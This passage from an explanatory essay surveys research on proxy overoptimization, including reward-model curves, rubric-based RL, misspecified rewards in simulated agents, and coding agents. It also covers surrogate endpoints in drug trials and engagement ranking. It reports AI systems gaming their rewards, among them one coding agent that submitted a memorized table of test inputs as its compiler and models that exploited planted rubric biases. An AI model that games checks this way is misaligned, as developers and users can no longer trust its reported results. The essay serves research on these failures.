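- A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy. It only made the run settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. On the fitted curve, it would also cross zero at about the same KL.
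- Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Such a proxy is useless but fairly safe, because choosing at random leaves the average where it started.

Gao and colleagues also calculate what would happen if developers trained a new reward model on fresh labels at regular intervals. With k rounds of equal length, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes d(α − β log d + β log k), so the point where the curve falls below its start is k times as far away in d and k² times as far in KL. For four rounds, that is 16 times as far in KL. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

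The rise and fall also appears outside experiments with gold models. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had people judge summaries from language models trained against a learned reward model, and found that light optimization improved the summaries while heavy optimization made them worse. Aouad and colleagues note that Rafailov and colleagues (2024) also found an inverted U in direct preference methods, which train a policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. Quality can follow an inverted U without falling below its starting point.

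### Can the curve turn more than once?

Khalaf and colleagues try to explain the shape of these curves with a theorem about methods that have one setting, θ, for optimization pressure, such as n in best-of-n. The theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded and that, as θ rises, the proportional rate of change in an output's probability is greater for outputs with higher proxy scores. Of any two outputs, the higher-scoring one therefore keeps becoming relatively more likely. According to the theorem, the average true reward then either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once.

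Despite its title, the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem allows true reward to improve steadily. A curve can take one of four shapes, and the paper argues that the shape depends on how true reward changes with proxy score at the two ends of the ranking.

| Shape of the curve | True reward among the lowest-scoring outputs | True reward among the highest-scoring outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises with the score, or is flat | Rises, or is flat |
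| Rise, then fall ("reward hacking") | Rises | Falls |
| Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls, or is flat | Falls, or is flat |

An imperfect proxy can therefore produce any of the four. Wahi's proxy that overstates every output by the same amount belongs in the top row.

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose outputs are either good (1) or bad (0), and the proxy ranks them so that the lowest half are bad, the next 45% are good, the next 4.9% are bad and the top 0.1% are good. A single draw is good 45% of the time. The best of 4 by proxy score is good 76% of the time, the best of 80 only 9%, and the best of 5,000 more than 99%. This case meets the theorem's conditions, but the curve turns twice. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with θ. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true reward turns at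 most once as proxy score increases.

That extra condition is plausible for many proxies, but it affects how a measured curve should be read. In this example, the average is below its starting value from 17 samples to about 600. An experiment that ended at 10 samples would show an improvement, and one that ended at 200 a severe reversal. One that ended at 5,000 would make the proxy look nearly perfect.

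The table can also mislead about the start of a curve. Let u be the share of outputs with a lower proxy score than a given output, and suppose that output's true reward is 0.5 + u − 1.5u². True reward then rises with the proxy score over the lowest third of outputs and falls over the rest, so according to the table the curve should rise and then fall. But the average true reward of the output with the highest proxy score is 0.50 with one sample, 0.42 with two and 0.30 with four. The formula for this average peaks at 0.37 samples, below the minimum of one, so the curve falls from the start. Whether a curve first rises or falls depends on how true reward and proxy score are related across all outputs, as in the covariance rule, not just among the lowest-scoring ones.

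Immediate decline is the most dangerous shape for a developer who expects an inverted U, because results on the intended goal worsen from the start, with no initial rise to serve as a warning. A developer who compares best-of-16 with best-of-64 would see a modest loss and might go back to 16. They would need to compare against a single draw to see that the right choice was to use no proxy at all.

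### Testing the shapes

Khalaf and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, a small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores served as the true reward. They built a proxy that matched these scores except for the best summaries, from the top 5% to the top 20%, where it reversed them. As the number of samples grew, the true reward rose and then, in their word, collapsed.

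However, this design cannot push true reward below its starting point. The summary that such a proxy ranks first is the worst of the reversed portion, which is still at the 80th to 95th percentile of true reward. Even unlimited optimization would therefore give a summary much better than an ordinary one.

The second experiment used trained proxies, so the errors were not planted. Khalaf and colleagues trained 32 small reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on labels from a larger gold model. They trained one for each combination of four dataset sizes (10,000 to 80,000 comparisons), two label conditions (none or 25% flipped) and four random seeds. They then applied best-of-n to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each.

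The rise and fall in true reward was more pronounced when the labels were noisy and the data scarce. Optimizing some proxies lowered the true reward from the start, so the best policy for these was the reference policy. In a few cases with noisy labels, the true reward fell or stayed flat at low and moderate numbers of samples, then rose. Khalaf and colleagues do not count how many proxies produced each pattern, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a proxy that causes an immediate decline, but not how often this happens. The reward models were also tiny, so the immediate declines are better evidence about weak proxies than about strong ones.

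### Training with rubrics and model judges

When a task has no answer key, developers often train language models with *rubrics*. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to one prompt. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The rubric and the judge are both proxies. Several groups published curves for this kind of training in 2026.

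In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, using a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded answers to new prompts. On science questions, the largest model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 67.5% around step 200, then fell to about 46% by step 600, while its score from the cheap judge kept improving. Answers late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

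The loss of more than 21 points is a reversal only if the untrained model scored above 46%, and the paper's table of results doesn't include that score. Yang and colleagues point out that if the stronger judge were biased by a constant amount, the whole curve would move up or down without changing shape. The same argument applies to a comparison with the starting point, but it fails if the judge's bias depends on the style of the answers, which training changes.

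Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do report scores for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it with either a weak judge, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on 76% to 83% of criteria, or a strong one, which agreed on 92%. The panel then graded the answers. The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics. All scores are percentages.

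| Measure | Judge used in training | Untrained | Peak | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, medical | Weak | 24.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 |
| Panel, science | Weak | 30.2 | 35.7 | 35.3 |
| HealthBench | Weak | 21.4 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| HealthBench | Strong | 21.4 | 31.9 | 31.6 |

None of these is a reversal. Even with the weak judge, the HealthBench score gave back only about a fifth of its gain.

The result changes when the judges work without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three leading models compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When asked for an overall judgment without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The untrained model's average overall rating was 4.91 out of 7, compared with 3.89 for the trained model. Training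 had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. The untrained model also won the comparison without the rubric in the other three runs. The closest was science with the strong judge, where the trained model won 37.6% of the time.

The disagreement is clearest on HealthBench, because both measures cover the same benchmark. During training, the rubric score rose from 21.2% to 30.8% while the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Whether this counts as a reversal depends on which measure is closer to what patients and doctors want.

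Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward what an answer includes and give little weight to what it should avoid. In the rubrics they trained on, about 90% of the weight went to content that should be present and less than 9% to correctness or to content that should be absent. This fits the first view well, since brevity is an omitted attribute and conflicts directly with coverage when space is limited.

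The overall ratings also depend on the judges' instructions, which told them to give special attention to accuracy and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges with different instructions might have rated the longer answers higher. The number of incorrect claims, counted separately, did rise as the answers grew, which supports part of the judges' verdict.

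### Planted biases

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built an error into the proxy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The bonus is large, since they counted an answer as successful if its rubric score was above 0.5. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. The table gives the model's post-training scores on a benchmark for the task it was trained on.

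| Training | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | Not exploited |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Four of the six exploited bonuses left the model worse than it was before training. The other two removed much of the benefit of training but left health scores above the starting score of 42.8. Wang and colleagues mainly compare these runs with rubric-only training, and all six did worse than that baseline.

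The second view helps explain which bonus did the most damage. Early in the instruction-following run, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, so the self-praise bonus overrated the poorer answers, and it led to the lowest score. But words expressing certainty were slightly more common in successful answers, and rewarding them still caused a reversal. That reversal looks like a case of causal Goodhart.

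On WritingBench, a general test of writing, the untrained model scored 4.5 and every trained model scored lower, including the two trained on the rubric alone (4.4 and 4.1). Those last two drops are small and come from single runs. Still, training that improved performance on the training task would count as a reversal if the goal were better writing in general.

### Stopping before the crossing

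A toy example from Khalaf and colleagues shows how much a result can depend on where the experiment ends. The true reward of an output is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is again the share of outputs with lower proxy scores. The best outputs are close to the top of the proxy's ranking, but the very highest-scoring ones are worthless. The average true reward under best-of-n is shown below, scaled so that the best possible output scores 1.

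| Samples | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.68 |
| 80 | 0.32 |
| 156 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

One of their plots covers 1 to 80 samples. By 80, the curve has lost almost three-quarters of its gain but is still well above its starting point, so the plot shows only a decline from the peak. The curve falls below its starting point at 156 samples, whereas Gao and colleagues' ratio of 4 would put that crossing at about 1,700. Their ratio describes the reward models they tested, and a proxy whose errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring samples can cross much sooner.

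Researchers have practical reasons to stop optimizing early. Each doubling of n in best-of-n doubles the compute but adds only about 0.7 to the KL, and a clear decline in true reward is enough to demonstrate overoptimization. Published experiments therefore probably understate how often a curve would eventually fall below its starting value. They also overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because researchers who want to see a decline choose small proxies, noisy labels or planted biases.

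Because those two distortions act in opposite directions, we can't use the published curves to estimate how often scores fall below the starting point. Studies usually find a decline from the peak, whether they use gold models, trained proxies or rubrics. They less often find that the measure researchers chose in advance falls below its starting point. The clearest cases come from some of Khalaf and colleagues' weakest proxies and four of Wang and colleagues' six exploited biases. Readers could classify many more curves if papers reported the untrained model's score beside the peak and final scores, which would take one extra evaluation.

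## Do more capable agents reverse the goal more often?

Developers can also optimize a proxy harder by using a more capable agent. On the first view, greater capability should make a flawed proxy more dangerous, so larger networks, longer training and better sensors should all tend to lower the true reward. The best-known evidence for this is from 2022 and involves reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

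### Four environments and nine proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated environments. In one, the agent drove some of the cars in highway traffic. In another, it tightened or relaxed social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak. A third agent gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and a fourth played Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies. The researchers wrote nine proxies for these tasks, each wrong in one of three ways:

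- *Misweighting*: the proxy includes the right things in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for hard acceleration.
- *Ontological*: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as high average speed instead of short commutes.
- *Scope*: the proxy covers only part of the area that matters, such as the traffic near a merge.

Pan and colleagues then varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. Under five of the nine proxies, the true reward dropped as the networks grew. In four of those cases, the true reward fell sharply at some size, while the proxy reward jumped and the agent began to behave differently. The researchers call these changes phase transitions and warn that a developer could not predict them by extrapolating from smaller agents.

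The clearest case is a highway merge where the goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Smaller networks learned to let the car on the ramp merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are traveling at 100 km/h and letting one more in would slow everyone to 94. The average speed is 94 if the car merges and about 95 if it stops, so stopping it scores higher on the proxy. The stopped car adds a single zero to the average however long it waits, but its commute keeps getting longer.

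In the pandemic task, the proxy covered health and the economy but left out political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This did well on the proxy because it kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it meant strict rules when the public could see few signs of illness. In the diabetes task, the true reward was the cost of treatment, and the proxy was the patient's health risk, which many patients would consider the better goal. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that total costs rose, even after counting the savings from fewer emergency visits.

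Four proxies caused no drop in the true reward as the networks grew. One gave too little weight to acceleration in traffic, and another gave too little to health in the pandemic. The other two were in Riverraid. One rewarded the plane for surviving and for shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it was safe but scored nothing.

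Pan and colleagues also tested three measures of capability other than network size. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the same proxy had caused no drop as the networks grew. In the traffic simulation, agents with finer control over acceleration earned a lower true reward. In the pandemic simulation, agents with more test results earned a slightly lower true reward. The proxy reward hardly changed in these last two experiments, so the agents had not become better at optimizing it, and their losses are weak evidence that stronger optimization does harm.

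### Worse than smaller agents, or worse than the start?

All these drops are relative to smaller or less precise agents, or to earlier points in training. Pan and colleagues don't report scores for untrained agents, so their results alone cannot show a reversal.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later studied three of the same environments, along with a chatbot and a tomato-watering robot. For each task, they chose a sensible base policy as a starting point, such as a standard model of human driving for the traffic simulator. They then trained agents on a proxy with no penalty for departing from that policy. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, where higher is better.

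| Task | Proxy | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | Favors low insulin costs over health | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | Small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not tested |

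All five are reversals. The last column shows that the agents could do better, since training on the true reward beat the base policy in all four tasks where Laidlaw and colleagues tried it.

The first view explains the traffic and pandemic results well. Cars on the highway and cars on the ramp compete for the same road, and a commute can get worse without limit. For the pandemic, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the weights in each reward. Infections have a weight of 10 in both the proxy and the true reward. Political cost has the same weight in the true reward but is missing from the proxy.

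Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the roles of health and cost, making health the goal and cost the main concern of the proxy, so their diabetes result does not confirm Pan and colleagues' finding. It does show how a reversal can build up over time, even when each decision stays close to the reference policy. An agent can give only slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy would, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

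The chatbot's gold reward clearly fell below its starting point, which is rare in published overoptimization curves. However, the conditions were extreme. In Liu and colleagues' version of this task, the proxy has 70 million parameters and the model that supplies the true reward has 8 billion. Few developers would train a chatbot against such a small proxy with no penalty.

Two of Pan and colleagues' five drops, in average speed and political cost, therefore have close counterparts among Laidlaw and colleagues' reversals. The diabetes drop has a counterpart only if the goals are swapped. The other two drops, both in traffic, are supported only by comparisons with smaller networks. Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties, not network sizes, so their reversals do not show that greater capability caused them. Pan and colleagues' experiments show an effect of capability but do not include a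 starting policy for comparison. Adding a base policy's score to their plots would show whether larger agents fall below it more often.

A weak correlation between proxy and goal doesn't explain most of these failures. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation under every base policy. Pan and colleagues usually found one too, even in fully trained agents, but the correlation was negative for average speed at the merge. When humans drive, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes, so even the sign of a correlation can depend on which policy generates the data.

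### Atari agents and a frozen reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player. A reward model then learned from comparisons between pairs of clips under two seconds long, and the agents trained on its predictions. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons by checking which clip earned more points. The reward model received new comparisons throughout training, so it could correct its mistakes.

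The researchers then froze the reward model from their best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than before in any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. Its predicted reward climbed while its real score collapsed, because it had found behavior that the reward model scored too highly.

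| Game | Expert's average score | Agent with an updated reward model | Agent trained on the game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |

Ibarz and colleagues show the frozen-model scores only on charts, where the scores are far below those in the middle column. These are large declines, but an untrained agent is a very low baseline. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons without demonstrations made no progress, so an agent that loses all its points in those games is roughly back where an untrained one begins. The well-known agent that drove a racing boat in circles to collect bonus targets, and never finished the race, also missed the intended goal without reversing it, because an untrained agent would not have finished either.

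An agent that has already learned to imitate an expert has more performance to lose. Training on the learned reward improved on imitation in eight of the nine games, though in two of them only under some conditions. In Private Eye, it left agents well below the level of imitation alone, and Ibarz and colleagues call the feedback "seriously damaging". Because these agents began by imitating the expert, this is probably a reversal, even though the reward model was not frozen. Points are rare in Private Eye, so most pairs of clips contained none and gave the reward model little to learn from. The problem went away when the researchers added automatic comparisons that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's. This fits the third view, since better evidence about the same goal was enough to fix the problem.

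### Why the true reward can turn down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains declines like these with geometry. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a cube. Its corners are policies that never act at random.

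A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space. Optimizing a proxy means moving as far as possible in its direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, measured within the polytope, shows how well the two rewards agree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies in the same order.

If the angle is less than 90° and the agent starts inside the polytope, its first steps raise both rewards. Eventually it reaches a boundary, where the frequency of some action is zero and can't go lower. From there, it can raise the proxy only by moving along the boundary, which may lower the true reward.

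Suppose an agent divides its time among three activities, A, B and C. Each hour of A has a true reward of 3 and a proxy reward of 8, each hour of B has a true reward of 8 and a proxy reward of 7, and each hour of C has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. The shares of time must add up to 100%, so the possible policies form a triangle. The agent starts with equal shares and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

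| Point on the path | Time on A, B, C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33%, 33%, 33% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Reaches the wall | 53%, 47%, 0% | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| True reward back at its starting value | 80%, 20%, 0% | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| End | 100%, 0%, 0% | 8.0 | 3.0 |

The agent first cuts its time on C, the worst activity by both measures. Once that time reaches zero, it can raise the proxy only by moving time from B to A. Each hour moved adds one point of proxy reward and subtracts five points of true reward. An agent too weak to go beyond cutting C would end with a true reward of 5.3, while a stronger one would end with less true reward than it started with.

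The two directions in this example are about 50° apart. If the proxy had given A 7 points and B 8, the angle would be about 37°, and the agent would end at B, the best corner of the triangle. A small change in the proxy can therefore turn a reversal into the best possible result. Marklund and colleagues use a similar triangle in their example of an agent that stays at a stepping stone. There too, tilting the reward slightly too far selects the wrong corner.

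In a triangle, the true reward starts to fall at a wall when the line perpendicular to that wall lies between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction. This is less likely when the two directions are close together. With more states and actions, the path meets many walls. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy rises more and more slowly per unit of distance along the path. Later walls are therefore closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, which makes the true reward more likely to fall.

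Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random reward, and started from a policy that chose actions at random. In 19.3% of runs, the true reward ended below its highest point. The runs that ended with a lower true reward than the random policy are among these, but they do not report how many there were.

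The declines were also small on average. In a further set of random environments, the researchers varied how much the agent cared about future rewards, which is a rough measure of foresight. On their fitted line, the average decline, including runs with no decline, rises from about 0.3% of the possible range of true reward for an agent with no foresight to 1% for one with the most. In these environments, foresight was a weaker predictor of decline (correlation 0.07) than the direction of the proxy's error, measured as the angle between the two rewards (0.29). The number of states made no significant difference.

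The walls may also explain the abrupt changes in the traffic experiments. Letting a car merge and stopping it on the ramp are separate behaviors, more like two corners than two points on a smooth path. Pan and colleagues define capability as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. If a larger network can reach a corner that a smaller one cannot, behavior may change abruptly as network size increases. But Karwowski and colleagues varied optimization pressure, not network size, so they did not test this explanation.

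### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer results do not show that greater capability reliably makes outcomes worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrected the proxies in the pandemic and diabetes environments, then increased the optimization pressure by training new agents on them for longer than before. Longer training further improved the pandemic policy, but the diabetes policies became worse when training ran much longer than it had during the correction.

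The strongest evidence against the 2022 pattern comes from coding agents. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests checked whether those features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test combined all three. The difference between the two pass rates measures how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

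Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Even the best models had some gap, and it grew with the size of the task. For every tenfold increase in program length, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. In one case, an agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs as its compiler.

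Giving the agents more steps to revise their programs did not help in the way a stronger model did. The gap remained, and the worst cases often became more severe. Capability and optimization pressure had different effects here, although Pan and colleagues had treated capability as a form of pressure. The agents in their study learned only from the proxy, so a larger network mainly made them better at pursuing it. A language model has also learned what programmers usually want. A stronger model can use that knowledge to write a program that works, while a weaker one might patch each feature just enough to pass its test.

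In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger policies also did not overoptimize noticeably sooner than smaller ones. But neither result provides much evidence about reversal. The coding agents start with placeholder code that implements almost nothing, so their hidden-test scores can hardly fall. A large gap between visible-test and hidden-test scores means that the visible tests overstated the program's quality, not that the agent made the program worse.

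Knowing what people want also doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes three skills that a model can acquire in training: judging whether its own answer is correct, recognizing that an evaluator is checking the answer, and working out what the evaluator fails to check. A model with all three could use them to satisfy both the evaluator and the task, or to find wrong answers that the evaluator will accept. Greater skill makes both easier, so a developer can't predict from a capability test alone which the model will do.

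In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), greater capability did not help, and training on a proxy caused a reversal. The task was to make a decision and give the reasons that really led to it. When asked to choose those reasons without further training, models from 14 billion parameters up to the largest available did about equally well, with precision between 0.50 and 0.54. The researchers concluded that the problem was what the models had learned to aim for, not their capacity. They then trained a model already fine-tuned for the task for 150 steps against a flawed automatic checker. The proxy reward reached 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The loss is modest, and the test set had only 96 cases, but the drop is measured from the model's own starting point. A second checker, which looked only at the decision, almost immediately gave every answer full marks. The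 model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, and its true reward fell only to 0.714, a change smaller than the reported margin of 0.024.

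## Does ranking by engagement leave users worse off?

Most large social media platforms choose which posts to show by predicting what each user will click, like, share or keep watching. These actions, called *engagement*, are easy to count and bring in advertising revenue. They are a proxy for at least two goals, giving users something they value and keeping those users for years. Many critics would add a third goal, avoiding damage to public life. Ranking by engagement can help with one of these goals and hurt another, so it matters whose loss a study measures and which baseline it uses.

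In the four-attribute feed, well-being suffered because it competed with engagement for screen space. A feed can also fail because anything that raises engagement also affects users in other ways. A new ranking may increase clicks and, through a separate effect, make users' lives worse, even if the people who click most are usually the most satisfied. Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in drug trials.

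### The surrogate paradox

Clinical trials often measure a *surrogate*, an outcome that is quicker or cheaper to observe than the one that matters, such as tumor growth in place of death from cancer. In a *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the true outcome, but makes the true outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats.

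After a heart attack, people with frequent extra beats from the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress these beats, also prevent deaths. Researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that the drug suppressed their extra beats. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to control, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

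The baseline for this reversal is unusually clear because the placebo group shows what would have happened without the drugs. The proxy had improved in every patient who entered the comparison. The drugs caused a net 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients, so if suppressing the beats prevented one death per 100, their other effects must have caused 5.8. The result may not apply to everyone with heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, notes that CAST enrolled a narrow, high-risk group and argues that doctors have often applied its findings too broadly.

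Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three situations that can produce the paradox:

- *Opposing paths.* The treatment harms the true outcome directly, by more than it helps through the surrogate.
- *Confounding.* Some other factor raises both the surrogate and the true outcome, so the two go together even if raising one does nothing for the other or harms it.
- *Different people.* The treatment improves the surrogate in some people, while the true outcome depends on the surrogate in others.

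All three can occur in a feed. For opposing paths, suppose a new ranking raises engagement by a, each unit of engagement is worth b to the user, and the ranking also has a direct effect c on the user's welfare, perhaps by provoking arguments. The user's welfare then changes by ab + c, so the user is worse off if c is below −ab. Confounding can occur if people with more free time both scroll more and feel happier, although scrolling does nothing for them.

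In the third situation, average welfare falls even though extra time on the platform doesn't directly harm anyone. Suppose half of a platform's users are heavy users who gain nothing from more time on it, and the other half are light users who gain one unit of welfare from each extra hour. Under a new ranking, heavy users spend two more hours a week on the platform and light users spend one hour less. Average engagement rises by half an hour a week, and average welfare falls by half a unit.

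The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a valid surrogate should capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome, which in the feed example means that c is zero. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A more practical check, which Shafie Khorassani and colleagues build on, is whether the treatments that improved the surrogate across many past trials also improved the true outcome. Platforms could do the same with the thousands of experiments they run. But even a strong relationship leaves a considerable risk of harm when typical effects are small. If the effects of past changes on engagement and welfare were both normally distributed around zero with a correlation of 0.8, about one in five of the changes that raised engagement would have lowered welfare.

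### Worse search results, more revenue

The closest online match to CAST is an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that these users each made over 10% more distinct queries and brought in over 30% more revenue than users who got the normal results. They had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads were now more relevant than the results beside them.

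Two of Bing's top long-term goals were its share of all searches and its revenue per search. A team that judged experiments by queries and revenue alone would have kept the bug. The bug gave users worse search results than normal Bing did, though it didn't come from optimizing anything.

It is less clear that Microsoft would have lost too. Kohavi and colleagues argue that it would, because people would eventually move to a competitor, but the experiment did not measure this. They split the number of distinct queries per month into three factors:

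queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

If the whole 10% gain came from queries per session and lasted, Bing could have lost about 9% of its sessions before its total queries fell below where they started. With a lasting 30% gain in revenue per session, it could have lost about 23% before its total revenue did. A company could therefore harm its users for some time before it saw a problem in its own totals.

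An experiment cannot measure the first factor, the number of users, because its design fixes how many users are in each group. Kohavi and colleagues recommend raising the second, sessions per user, because satisfied people come back. They want the third, queries per session, to fall as long as users still finish what they came to do, since fewer queries can also mean that people gave up.

*Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* found some evidence that people do leave. In three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, with data on 10 million users, people avoided the site after seeing intrusive ads there.

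### Ads that users learn to ignore

Google ran into a slower version of this problem. A search engine can earn more today by showing more ads, but if the ads are poor, users may learn not to click on ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this *ads blindness*. A short experiment doesn't detect it because users haven't changed their habits yet.

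Running the experiment for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the immediate effect of extra ads varies with the season and other changes to the site. These variations can be larger than the effect of learning. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore showed two groups different ads for several months, then showed both the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned.

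To track this learning, the researchers added a group that saw the new ads for only one day, with different people each day. On any given day, this group and the long-term group saw the same kind of page, but only the long-term group had had time to adapt. For ten different changes, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing, and good ads raised it.

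This kind of learning can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose extra ads raise clicks per search by 10% at first, but users then become 15% less willing to click. Clicks per search end up 6.5% below where they started, although a test lasting a few days would have shown a 10% gain.

Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. If so, the heavier ad load had been losing Google money while seeming to bring it in, and so working against the company's own long-run goal. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the paper their article summarizes, describes the prospects for other websites more cautiously, as "neutral, or even positive". If the effect on revenue were neutral, the extra ads would have annoyed users without earning anything.

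### When people keep scrolling against their own wishes

Bing and Google could correct these mistakes out of self-interest, because their long-run aims were close to their users' interests. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan consider a harder case, in which a platform sincerely wants to make users happy but can observe only engagement. Users have two conflicting sets of preferences. With one, they respond impulsively to the next item, and with the other, they weigh the whole session against other ways of spending the time.

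A simplified version shows when more engagement means less welfare. A user opens an app and sees a run of worthwhile items. When these run out, the user wants to stop, but after each item gives in to impulse with probability p and looks at another item, which is worthless. Each worthwhile item has a value of 2, and every item takes time worth 1 that the user could have spent on something else.

| Design of the app | Worthwhile items | Worthless items | Total viewed | User's welfare |
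|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive pull | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| p = 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| p = 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| p = 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |
| Better content, no impulsive pull | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

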